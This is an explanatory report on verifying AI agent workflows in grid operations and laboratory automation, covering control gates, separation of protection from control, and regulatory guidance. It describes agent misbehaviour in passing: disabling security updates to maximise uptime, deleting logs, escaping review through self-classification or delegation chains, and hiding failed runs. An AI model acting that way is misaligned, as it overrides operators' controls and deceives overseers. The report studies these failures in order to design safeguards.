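# Verifying AI agent workflows in science and critical infrastructure

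## Agents, workflows and what it means to verify them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A chatbot asked about a power grid only produces text, while an agent built on the same language model can open a computer model of the grid, run a simulation, read the result and decide what to run next. Engineers now build agents for work that used to be done by several specialists, including studies of electricity networks and the planning of chemical experiments. Verifying an agent's work means establishing that it meets stated requirements. This matters most when the agent's actions affect physical equipment, because some physical errors, such as releasing a toxic gas, cannot be reversed.

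The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and gives its arguments. Software outside the model reads the message, runs the function and returns the result as text. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an agent system for grid studies in which one tool loads and solves a standard test network and another changes the load at a single point and solves again. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the general cycle: the agent observes, reasons, acts and updates its memory until some condition ends the loop. Many of the checks are at the tool call because that is the only point where text turns into action.

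Longer tasks usually go through an orchestrator, the component that splits a task, hands the parts to agents or tools and collects the results. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives the example of a financial planner told to draw up a budget and invest $1,000. The orchestrator, which the paper calls a "host agent", has one agent gather market data, another calculate the risk and another make the investment.

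This plan can be drawn as a workflow graph, with the steps as nodes and the permitted transitions as edges. An edge from the risk calculation to the investment means that the investment may start once the calculation has finished. Some orchestrators create a new graph for every request. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026), a paper from the company MedFlow, restricts the agent to writing, choosing and launching diagrams that go through approval before they run, so reviewers can examine them in advance. In both cases, each run produces a trace, the ordered record of its events.

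### What agents do in grids and laboratories

GridMind has one agent for optimal power flow (finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within the network's limits) and one for contingency analysis (simulating the loss of one line or transformer at a time to see what overloads). A conventional solver does the arithmetic. With each of six language models from 2025, the power-flow agent succeeded in every run on a standard network of 118 buses (nodes where lines, generators or loads meet). There was no reference answer for the contingency analysis. With five of the models, that agent identified the same five critical lines and a worst overload of 137%, but with GPT-5 Mini it identified a slightly different set and a worst overload of 165%.

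*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to control. Its planning agent proposes switch operations, battery use or load reductions to clear a violation of voltage or line limits. A second agent applies the plan to a sandboxed copy of the network, and a third recomputes the power flow and undoes the change if it made no improvement. Four of the six models tested cleared every scenario, and the other two cleared 63% and 44%. All the tests were simulations on networks of at most 69 buses. The paper introduces the system as an exploration that is not ready for production, which fits the evidence better than its closing claim that the system's safeguards make it suitable for critical infrastructure.

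Much of the other published grid work is at a similar stage. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) connects agents to PSS®E, a commercial analysis package from Siemens. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a "first step" toward agent-driven studies at transmission operators and requires human oversight. Al-Refai and colleagues cite GAIA, a dispatch assistant that leaves final decisions to human dispatchers, as an example of advice to operators. None of these systems switches equipment on a live grid. *A-CPES* (2026) argues for handing agents a whole operating loop but acknowledges that existing energy automation does single designated tasks and that none of it initiates, plans or closes such a loop.

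Laboratory agents do comparable work with smaller equipment, and they are closer to controlling it directly. They draft a procedure, turn it into instrument commands and read the measurements. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots perform them, so a command can reach the equipment without a person reading it first.

### Two worked examples

The laboratory example is an overnight synthesis. In the evening, a chemist asks for a compound by morning and goes home. A planning agent drafts the procedure, and an orchestrator sends its steps to the tools: a stock database, a robot arm, a dispenser, a stirred reactor with a heater and a thermometer, and a fume hood with an airflow sensor. One step adds a toxic reagent, and another holds the mixture at, say, 80 °C for six hours. If the reaction gives off heat faster than the vessel can lose it, the temperature rises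 uncontrollably. If the hood fails or the robot opens the wrong vessel, the reagent escapes. A technician is on call but not in the building.

The grid example follows a setting that Xia (2026) built for experiments in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*. A distribution feeder carries power from a substation to the homes and businesses of a district. Solar plants along the feeder push power back up the line, which raises the voltage near them, so the operator sometimes curtails them by capping the power they export. At midday, a few curtailed plants request a higher cap. An agent studies the request and proposes new settings. The proposal then goes to a runtime gate, a component outside the agent that approves or rejects each proposed action before it takes effect. The gate tests the proposal on a digital twin, which is a computer model of the feeder kept up to date with measurements and records.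 Requests that the gate rejects go to a human operator.

Engineers state voltage limits in per unit (pu), the ratio of actual to nominal voltage, so that the same limits can apply at every voltage level. Xia uses a band of 0.95 to 1.05 pu, following the American standard ANSI C84.1. On a 120-volt supply, that is 114 to 126 volts. Suppose the highest measured voltage on the feeder is 1.035 pu and the release would add 0.010 pu. The result, 1.045 pu, is within the limit. But if a sensor read low and the true starting value was 1.042 pu, the same release raises the voltage to 1.052 pu and exposes customers' equipment to voltage above the limit. Refusing every release isn't a solution either, because it wastes usable solar power.

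### How errors travel between agents

Splitting such a job among several agents often brings minimal measured gains over using a single agent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of published failure studies, reports this finding from an analysis of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. About 42% of the failures came from specification and design, such as ambiguous roles or a missing stopping rule. About 37% came from agents working at cross purposes or with incomplete information from one another.

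Handovers between agents are one source of the trouble. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a reviewing agent correctly identify a condition that blocked an action, such as a missing approval, then passed the task to an executing agent that saw only a handover note. When the note carried the condition unchanged, the executor never took the forbidden action. After several rounds of summarising, 97.2% of the notes had weakened or lost the condition, and the executor took the forbidden action in 31.9% of episodes. Notes that deferred responsibility to someone else weakened fewer conditions (76.7%) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8%). The notes often still mentioned the subject of the condition but no longer made clear that it was mandatory. In the laboratory, "do not heat until the hood airflow is confirmed" might become "airflow check pending".

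In that study, Sun and colleagues restored four items to a set of degraded notes: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can resolve it and what to do meanwhile. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The tasks were synthetic office requests, and the experimenters chose handovers likely to lose such information, so the percentages are poor estimates for a working laboratory or control room. The results do show that correctly detecting a problem upstream does not by itself prevent forbidden actions downstream.

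An error that survives one handover tends to spread further. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces failures and finds a median of five recorded hops between an error's origin and its visible symptom. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that the spread of a planted false claim depended on the workflow's shape. In a chain, the claim advanced one agent at a time. In a star, where a hub serves all the workers, it reached every agent as soon as the hub adopted it. In a mesh, where agents broadcast to each other, it spread almost at once. An orchestrator is a hub, so its output deserves closer checking than a worker's.

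Shared state also creates timing problems. Allegrini and colleagues describe a reporting agent that queries a database before another agent has confirmed that the data are available, and so writes a report on incomplete data. On the feeder, two agents might each check a separate release that would add 0.010 pu to the recorded voltage of 1.035 pu. Each correctly calculates 1.045 pu, but if both releases go ahead and their effects add up at the same point, the voltage there will be 1.055 pu.

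An agent without access to a sensitive tool can send an innocent-sounding request to an agent that has access, and in effect act with that agent's permissions. Allegrini and colleagues call this privilege escalation through a delegation chain. Delegation can also get around a safeguard without any ill intent. In 149 of 240 episodes in one set of tests from *EAIR* (2026), a study of business workflows, the routing bypassed the reviewer who held the relevant policy.

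### Why per-step reliability is not enough

If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = p^n.$$

If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole run succeeds with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so about two runs in three contain at least one failure. Morris and colleagues calculate that 90% overall success requires about 99% at each of the ten steps. With a hundred steps, the same target requires about 99.9% per step.

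Independence means that the outcome of one step carries no information about the others. This is a strong assumption, and without it the 90% figure barely constrains how many runs succeed. If all the failures fall in the same runs, say because every step needs a database that is down, then 90% of runs succeed. If no two failures fall in the same run, every run can contain one failure, so that none succeeds. Real workflows depart from independence in both directions. Morris and colleagues mention shared outages on one side, and retries and human fallback on the other. *Maat* (2026) treats $p^n$ as useful "only as intuition", because later agents build on what earlier agents wrote and can amplify an early defect.

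Checks between steps can raise the chance that the whole workflow succeeds. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and a check catches nine failed steps in ten, never rejects good work and allows one retry, which also succeeds 90% of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.981$, and ten independent steps all succeed with probability of about 83%. The gain is smaller if the check tends to miss the errors that the agent makes.

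Another reason not to certify a success rate is that it counts a failed stock lookup, which delays work by a minute, the same as a failed fume hood. People responsible for a laboratory or a power feeder need to rule out particular events, so they have to write those events down.

### Policies, properties and truth

A policy is a rule stating which actions are permitted, required or forbidden, and under what conditions. In policy-bound automation, actions take effect only if they satisfy the stated policies, and a mechanism outside the agent enforces this. External enforcement matters because the model may misread an instruction in its prompt, such as never to exceed 1.05 pu, or lose it in a summary. If only a gate can change the export caps, the agent cannot change them by making a persuasive argument. The gate can still make wrong decisions if its data are wrong.

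Verifying a workflow means showing that it obeys stated properties, while validating it means asking whether those properties are the right ones. Suppose the rule for a feeder limits the voltage at the substation to 1.05 pu. Every run may obey the rule while a house beside a solar plant at the far end gets 1.06 pu. Checking more runs against the rule will never reveal this, because the mistake is in the rule. Full verification also covers runs that nobody has seen yet, and current grid agents fall short of that. Al-Refai and colleagues find that they mostly check whether particular outputs are feasible, without proving that the agent's loop cannot produce an unsafe intermediate action.

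Whether the model's text is true is a separate question from both. Jin and colleagues print a GridMind run whose report rates convergence as "good" and lists no voltage or line limit violations. The same report gives a load of 4,242 MW and generation of 3,868.4 MW, a gap of 373.6 MW, although generation (with any imports) must cover load and losses. The reply flags the gap and suggests a reporting mismatch. That may well be the explanation, but someone has to go back to the solver to find out. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, observe that correct and incorrect numbers appear in the same confident format. They propose reporting a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit check. Repeating the run isn't enough, because, as Morris and colleagues note, a workflow can replay identically without its result being true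 of the world.

Two kinds of property recur in verification. A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens in any run, for example that the heater is never on while the hood airflow is below its minimum. A liveness property is a statement that something required eventually happens in every run, for example that each synthesis that starts eventually ends with the heater off and the reagent sealed. Allegrini and colleagues use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, to write 30 properties of orchestrators and their tasks, including both kinds.

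A workflow needs both kinds of requirement, because one that never starts the reaction still satisfies the heater rule. A trace that ends when the heater comes on without airflow is enough to prove a safety violation. No unfinished trace can prove that the reagent will never be sealed, because the next event might seal it. Engineers therefore often replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as turning the heater off within 30 seconds of an airflow alarm. This makes the requirement a safety property, because a trace can show that the deadline was missed. Engineers have to base the 30-second limit on the chemistry and the equipment, since it can't be derived from the logic.

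## What critical infrastructure requires of automated work

Critical infrastructure is the equipment that supplies essential services such as electricity, water and transport. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control the infrastructure's physical processes, as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in offices. Most requirements that OT owners set for an agent follow from the physical setting, and regulators have written some of them into guidance and law.

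### What the physical setting demands

The operator of a power feeder usually can't shut it down overnight for repairs, as an administrator can with a faulty office system, because homes and hospitals depend on the supply. If an agent fails, something else has to keep the voltage within limits, so automated work needs a fallback that runs without the agent.

Some grid operations also have strict time limits. On a 60 Hz grid, one cycle of alternating current lasts about 17 milliseconds, and protective relays commonly disconnect a short circuit within a few cycles. A language model that takes seconds to write a tool call is too slow for that job. It can adjust export caps, which allow minutes for a response, but the measurements it used may be out of date by the time the change takes effect. If the agent reads 1.035 pu at noon and its proposal takes effect at 12:05, the clouds may have cleared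 by then and raised the voltage. Each proposal therefore needs an expiry time, and the gate needs a fresh measurement.

Much of the equipment in critical infrastructure is old. The US grid's security rules have long allowed exceptions because utilities would otherwise have had to retire or replace long-lived equipment that lacks the required functions, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's order *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The order gives the example of a "black box" device with few configuration options. Such a device may be unable to check who sent a command or whether the sender still has permission, so the check has to happen before the command reaches it.

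Errors can also injure people or spread through a network. Energising a line that a crew is repairing can kill someone. To see how an error spreads, suppose three identical parallel lines carry 80 MW each and can carry 100 MW each. If a wrong command disconnects one, the other two have to carry 120 MW each. Their protection then disconnects them too, cutting off 240 MW of supply. An automated system therefore needs limits on the combined effect of its actions, and some actions need approval in advance because their effects cannot be reversed.

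### Where AI sits in a control system

Engineers often describe OT with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels from the physical process up to the business network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* uses the model to show where AI is found. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this guidance on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The feeder column below is an illustration.

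| Level | Equipment | On the feeder | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Voltage sensors, switches | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Controller of a solar plant | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance load |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or area | Screen on which an operator watches the feeder | Early warning of equipment faults |
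| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Historian (a database of past measurements) | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Office system that receives the solar plants' request | Language models and agents that improve business processes or analyse exported data |

According to CISA and its partners, predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, though this doesn't forbid other arrangements. GridMind would fit at the top because it only runs studies. The feeder agent is harder to place because it can study the request at level 4, but a new export cap has to reach a controller at level 1. The gate belongs on the path from the agent to the controller, at a point that every command has to pass.

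### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

The agencies' clearest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can present operators with invented information. "Safety" here means functional safety, the protection of people and property from the physical process. The warning still allows an agent to propose an export cap, provided that something else decides whether the cap is safe.

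CISA and its partners also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, citing safety and latency. If a system only gives recommendations, they suggest putting these through the site's existing change-management process. They warn that when a system directly influences control, a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. They suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to decide when a person should step in.

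Owners also need a way to revert to conventional automation or manual work, and thresholds for when to do so. The agencies let each site choose its thresholds. An agent with wrong figures may report that it is performing well, so a useful threshold relies on data the agent doesn't produce. On the feeder, the operator could compare the voltage the digital twin predicted for each release with the voltage a meter then recorded. If the two differ by more than, say, 0.005 pu three times in a row, the gate stops accepting proposals and the caps return to their conventional settings.

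Falling back on people only works if they can still do the job. The agencies warn that relying on AI can erode manual skills and that false alarms distract operators. They ask owners to compare false positives with the base rate of real events. This matters because most alarms can be false when real events are rare. Suppose a detector monitors 10,000 hours of operation, ten of which contain a real fault. If it catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other hours, it produces about 100 false alarms. Only about one alarm in twelve is real, even though the detector is right 99% of the time.

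The agencies want logs that make AI decisions traceable to an identity distinct from those of ordinary machines and users. If the agent logs in with an operator's account, an investigator can't tell whether the person or the agent raised a cap. The audit trail in their example of a maintenance system records timestamps, inputs and outputs.

They also prefer that OT networks push data out to AI systems rather than give them a standing connection into the network, which an attacker who took over the AI could use to reach the equipment. But the feeder agent has to send something back. One way to follow the advice is for the agent to leave its proposal in a buffer outside the OT network, with fixed fields for the plant, new cap and expiry time. The gate, inside the network, collects and checks the proposal, rejecting anything that doesn't fit the format. The agent never connects to a controller.

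The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge gaps in what they can recommend. Current international AI standards mostly address IT. AI systems may not meet the safety standards that OT requires, and it is unclear whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT.

### The 2026 guidance on agents

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom followed with guidance specifically on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It is written for IT environments and refers readers to the 2025 text for governance in OT. Its general advice, that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, is stricter than the earlier text's. In August, after an incident involving AI agents, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice to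 individuals.

On a strict reading, that excludes an agent that changes export caps by itself, because a wrong cap can damage customers' equipment. An agent that studies requests and drafts proposals is easier to defend. The agencies also want controls that keep an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work on its own, as would happen if the agent that studies requests gained the right to apply its own results.

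Under their recommendations, system designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and the agent has no say. If an agent could classify its own actions, it could avoid review by describing a large release as routine. The recommendations also require prior approval for high-impact actions and bar agents from changing their own privileges.

The agencies also recommend checking authorisation at each request. They describe a customer-support agent that received broad access at start-up and kept relying on stored permissions. An attacker who had compromised one of its components could use functions that should have required a new check each time. On the feeder, the same flaw would let an agent act at noon on a permission granted at 9 a.m., even if the operator had withdrawn it because a crew had started work.

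In another of their scenarios, someone asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend running agents in isolated areas where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

Two recommendations need adapting for physical equipment. The agencies want agents to stop and escalate to a person by default when a situation is uncertain. This is safe only if the ordinary controller keeps running the equipment. It works for the feeder agent because the existing caps stay in force while the operator considers the request. It would be dangerous for an agent that was itself regulating a process from second to second, since stopping would leave the process unattended.

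They also recommend rollback, which lets an operator return to a known good version, such as yesterday's software or an earlier export cap. But restoring the cap does not repair an appliance already damaged at 1.06 pu, so rollback cannot replace a check before the action.

The goal an owner gives an agent also matters. The agencies describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Infrastructure owners want to keep the supply running, but an agent that pursues this goal literally can remove safeguards that sometimes interrupt the supply for good reason.

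### Why protection is separate from control

Chemical plants and refineries had a related problem long before language models. The international standard IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems in the process industries. These systems use sensors, logic and final elements such as valves to bring a process to a safe state when it leaves its limits. An ordinary control system keeps the process running normally. If that control system does not itself meet the standard's requirements, it must be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system.

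A tank may have a controller that keeps the liquid at the right level and a separate trip that closes the inlet if the controller fails and the level gets too high. If both use the same sensor and it sticks at a low reading, the controller keeps filling the tank and the trip doesn't close the inlet. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because both safeguards fail at once through something they share.

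Even a little sharing can cost most of the protection. Suppose the controller fails dangerously once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and the trip fails to work one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the tank overflows

$$0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

times a year, or once in a thousand years. Now suppose that one controller failure in ten comes from a shared sensor and also disables the trip. The rate becomes

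$$0.1 \times \left(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01\right) = 0.0109,$$

which is about once in 92 years. The trip itself is as reliable as before, but the tank overflows almost eleven times as often.

An agent belongs on the control side of this division. It can propose a temperature or an export cap, but it should have no means of changing a trip setting, bypassing a protective function or altering the readings that function uses. The protective function also has to work when the agent is wrong, compromised or switched off. The overnight synthesis therefore needs a temperature cutout that has its own sensor and can disconnect the heater without going through the orchestrator. A small laboratory may fall outside the scope of IEC 61511, but the standard's reasoning about shared failures still applies.

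The feeder's runtime gate doesn't replace the relays and other protection on the network. The gate depends on a digital twin, measurements and a communication link, and the agent uses some of these too. Engineers could count the gate as a protective function only if they designed and tested it as one, to a stated safety integrity level (a grade of how reliably such a function works when needed).

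### Binding rules for the North American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which are mandatory security standards for the bulk power system (the high-voltage network and the large generators that supply it). FERC approves them for the United States. The US law behind them excludes local distribution, so they generally do not cover a feeder like the one in the example. They are still useful as a model, and they apply directly to an agent that works on control-centre systems for the transmission grid.

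CIP-007-6 currently requires operators to log successful and failed logins and any malicious code that their systems detect. Control centres generally have to keep these logs for at least 90 days. The logs could include the time an agent's account connected, but they don't have to include which voltage the agent read or why it proposed a new setting. A utility can therefore comply with the rule and still be unable to reconstruct an agent's decision.

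NERC's *CIP-010-4* covers change control and is meant to prevent and detect unauthorised changes to the bulk grid's computer systems. Operators keep a baseline, a record of each system's operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches, and have to authorise and document changes that depart from it. For several types of software change, they also verify the supplier's identity and the software's integrity where a method exists, according to *CIP-010-4 R1*, Ferris's (2025) summary for the Texas regional body.

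In March 2026, FERC approved 11 revised standards that will change these rules to accommodate virtual machines. Operators can create, move and delete virtual machines, which makes them hard to track with a fixed list of hardware and software. NERC's *CIP-010-5* will require operators to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of one or more cyber security controls, with some exclusions. The revised standards take effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), though utilities may adopt them earlier. IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) gives the same date for CIP-010-5 in Ontario.

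The new wording fits agents in one respect, because it is based on behaviour, but it leaves a gap. If a supplier updates a language model on its own servers, the agent's proposals may change although nothing at the utility has. CIP-010-5 requires the utility to authorise the update if it changes how a cyber security control behaves, and worse voltage advice may not count as such a change. To control these updates, a utility would have to add its own rule covering the model version, the prompt and the list of tools.

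The revised standards also let an operator use an alternative safeguard, without prior approval, where a system cannot perform a required action. FERC was concerned that nobody would see how often operators used this exception, so it ordered NERC to set criteria, make reporting mandatory and submit anonymised totals each year. An owner who connects an agent to an old controller could expect similar questions about exactly what the device cannot do and what protects it instead.

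### The EU AI Act and nuclear regulation

The original 2024 text of the EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible, including a way to stop the system in a safe state. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

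These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements for this group of uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains.

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in an essential sector is high-risk, and the feeder is hard to classify. The recitals of the 2024 text describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An agent that looks for room to export more solar power may not fit that description. The gate fits it better, but may not count as AI if it only runs a fixed power-flow calculation.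 Neither part could then be clearly covered, even though together they decide what voltage customers receive.

Nuclear regulators require a stricter form of separation. US rules incorporate IEEE 603, an engineering standard that requires a plant's safety systems to be independent of its other systems. In its 2023 strategic plan for artificial intelligence, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out notional levels of autonomy, from AI that informs a human decision-maker to a machine that decides without human intervention. It expected that systems with less human involvement might need more regulatory scrutiny. The plan helps the regulator prepare for applications but does not license any particular use, so an operator would still have to justify using an agent under the existing safety rules.

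### From requirements to evidence

NERC's measures for CIP-010-5 call for a documented process and evidence that the operator has implemented it. Providing that evidence can be difficult when a supplier hosts the model. *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), advice to utilities from the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that auditors on site may need documents from suppliers overnight, and that failing to demonstrate compliance often leads to a finding of non-compliance. Contracts with suppliers therefore have to secure access to the evidence before auditors ask for it.

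The table applies the requirements to the feeder. The numerical limits are illustrative, and each operator would have to derive its own from its equipment. The last column lists evidence an inspector could use to test each property without relying on the agent's account.

| Requirement | Checkable property | Evidence for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Service continues without the agent | If the agent is silent for 60 seconds, conventional control takes over and the voltage stays between 0.95 and 1.05 pu | Meter records from a test in which staff disconnected the agent |
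| Decisions use current data | The gate applies no cap based on a measurement more than 30 seconds old | Gate records with the times of measurement and application, taken from synchronised clocks |
| Protection is separate from control | The agent cannot write to relays, trip settings or protective sensors | Wiring and network diagrams, access lists, and a failed attempt to write from the agent's account |
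| People approve high-impact actions | No release above a set size takes effect without an approval for that exact release, and the agent cannot change the set size | Approval records matched to commands that the controllers received |
| Poor performance triggers a fallback | Three successive prediction errors above 0.005 pu suspend the agent's proposals | Results of a test with deliberately wrong predictions |
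| Permission is current | The gate checks the agent's permission for every command | A test in which staff withdraw permission during a run and the next command fails |
| Actions are attributable | Every proposal carries the agent's own identity, and the agent cannot alter the log | A sample of log entries, plus a failed attempt to edit one from the agent's account |
| The OT network stays closed to the agent | The agent's systems cannot open a connection into the network | Firewall settings and records of actual traffic |
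| Changes have authorisation | The gate refuses proposals from any model version, prompt or tool list that the operator has not approved | Approval and test records matched to the versions in use, including the supplier's records |
| Old equipment has an alternative safeguard | Every command to a controller that cannot check permissions passes through the gate | A document showing the device's limits, and a failed attempt to reach it by another route |

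## What scientific work requires of automated work

Automated scientific work has to control physical hazards, as work on infrastructure does, and also leave a record that lets people who weren't present check the result. The record is needed because a scientist must produce a finding that others can rely on, whereas the operator of a power feeder is satisfied if the voltage stays within limits all day. The balance between controlling hazards and keeping records differs between computation on clusters, physical experiments and regulated work such as making medicines.

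### What a wrong or unrecorded step costs

A wrong step on a computing cluster (many linked computers that share large jobs) mostly wastes machine time, unless it goes unnoticed. *Best Practices for Scientific AI Workflows*, a draft guide from the US Department of Energy by Britton, Cappello and colleagues, describes a bug in a grid-modelling team's data-loading code that confused two quantities a model had to learn, the load served and the output of the generator that balances the network. A bug like this may not cause a crash, because both quantities are plausible numbers. The team can correct the labels and rerun the job if it has kept its inputs and code, but if someone has overwritten the old files, it can't tell which earlier results to withdraw.

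Physical experiments use up samples and can hurt people. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, starts from the gap between commands that are valid code and commands that are safe to carry out. For example, "hold at 180 °C" is as valid as "hold at 80 °C", even if only the second is safe. The harm from an unrecorded step appears later. Suppose the robot finishes a bottle of solvent during the overnight synthesis and opens another that contains more water, and the yield halves. If the log records only "solvent, 50 ml", the chemist may spend weeks looking for the cause in the reaction itself.

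Drug manufacturers work under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules on how to make and test medicines and what records to keep. US law treats a drug as adulterated if its manufacture didn't follow GMP, even when nothing is wrong with the drug itself. A manufacturer that can't show how it made a batch may have to destroy it, just as it might if it had made the batch incorrectly.

### Repeating and tracing the work

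Another group should be able to repeat the work and trace each result to the data, code, settings and decisions behind it. For conventional software, saving the code and data makes much of this possible. An agent also makes decisions that the code doesn't contain. Suppose a language model ranks 1,000 candidate compounds and the workflow simulates the best 50. Running the model again may produce a different ranking, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model before another group can try.

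*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) sets out the minimum record for such a choice: the model version, the input it received, the rule or threshold, and the branch the workflow took. With this record, a second group can simulate the same 50 compounds without the model. If the first group kept the list, the second group can also simulate some of the 950 rejected compounds to check whether the ranking was good.

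Expecting a second group to reproduce a result exactly is often unrealistic. Britton and colleagues' grid team notes that training on different hardware can subtly change results. The record therefore has to include the hardware used, and the first group has to state how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce its result.

Failed and discarded runs belong in the record too. Suppose an agent tries 20 independent analyses of data that contain no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is

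$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

A reader who sees only the successful analysis will assume that the risk of a false positive was 5%. Agents make this old problem worse because they can try again with so little effort. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many machine-written papers to conferences, report the acceptances and never disclose the rejections. In a laboratory, a hidden failure can also be dangerous. If a mixture decomposed at 95 °C last month, the agent planning tonight's run needs that result.

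### The Department of Energy's draft

Britton and colleagues' draft, whose first release is dated May 2026, is part of the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. The team gathered about 143 responses from across the department and grouped the practices described in them into recurring patterns. Generative AI wrote large portions of the first text from the project teams' documents, and the team was still reviewing that text for accuracy.

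One of its more useful ideas is to separate exploratory work from governed work. Researchers can change files freely in their own workspace, but once they share, cite or deploy something, it gets a new version that nobody may edit. This applies to anything that can change a result, including prompts, model weights and the indexes that an agent searches. For example, a chemist can try ten prompts in an afternoon without paperwork, but the prompt that plans the overnight run has a fixed version.

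According to the draft, some teams are far from this. The grid team tags its code and released models with version numbers but doesn't formally version its data. Its processed data can change in place, which has made earlier results harder to reproduce.

One materials project uses a fast approximate model to predict the properties of atomic structures. With little extra computation, the model also produces a signal of how clear-cut each case is. An unclear signal can trigger a slower, more accurate calculation, but the team does not treat a clear signal as proof that the prediction is right.

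For physical systems, Britton and colleagues recommend approving narrow operating ranges one at a time, with a trusted controller to fall back on. They leave open which fallbacks the teams have and whether anyone has tested them under overload or loss of data. They also ask for examples of correction loops in production rather than prototypes. The draft is better evidence of what these teams consider good practice than of whether those practices work.

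### Fixed limits and free choices

Reviewers can approve a workflow graph in advance, as Morris and colleagues' GraphFlow requires, when they know what the steps will be. In research, the next step often depends on the last result. Alnasir describes DeepDriveMD, a system that simulates the motion of molecules, trains a model on the results and uses the model's predictions to choose further simulations. The graph for each new round therefore doesn't exist until the previous round has finished.

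It isn't practical for a reviewer to approve every sequence of experiments an agent might run. If the agent chooses among 20 experiments in each of ten rounds, there are $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion, possible sequences. But the reviewer can approve the limits that every experiment must respect and let the agent choose freely within them.

*Safe-SDL* borrows this idea from self-driving cars, whose makers define the conditions under which a car may drive itself. Let $x$ be the state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks of material. The permitted states are

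$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : c_i(x) \le 0,\quad i = 1, \dots, m\},$$

where each $c_i$ expresses one limit. For the overnight synthesis, a chemist might allow at most 85 °C in the reactor and require an airflow of at least 0.4 metres per second in the hood:

$$c_1(x) = T - 85, \qquad c_2(x) = 0.4 - v.$$

At 82 °C and 0.5 m/s, the values are −3 and −0.1, so the state is permitted. At 88 °C, the first value is +3, which breaks the limit whatever the agent's reason for raising the temperature. Within the limits, the agent can vary the temperature, the duration and the next set of conditions without approval.

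A permitted state can still lead to a forbidden one. Suppose the limit is 85 °C and the reaction keeps warming the mixture by 6 °C after the heater switches off. A heater that stays on until 84 °C will take the reactor to 90 °C, so it has to switch off by 79 °C. *Safe-SDL* therefore also defines the region of states from which the system can stay within its limits, and a runtime gate can test commands against that region.

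Some steps need checks even when every reading is normal. Nobody can take the toxic reagent back out of the mixture, so the chemist might require a fresh airflow reading and a person's approval before the robot adds it. The limits protect only against hazards that somebody thought of. Limits on temperature and airflow won't stop the robot from combining two incompatible chemicals at room temperature.

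Limits also hinder discovery. For example, the compound may need 95 °C, which is above the limit. The agent can then propose a wider limit and give its reasons, but a person outside the workflow must decide whether to approve it, and an approved limit is recorded as a new version.

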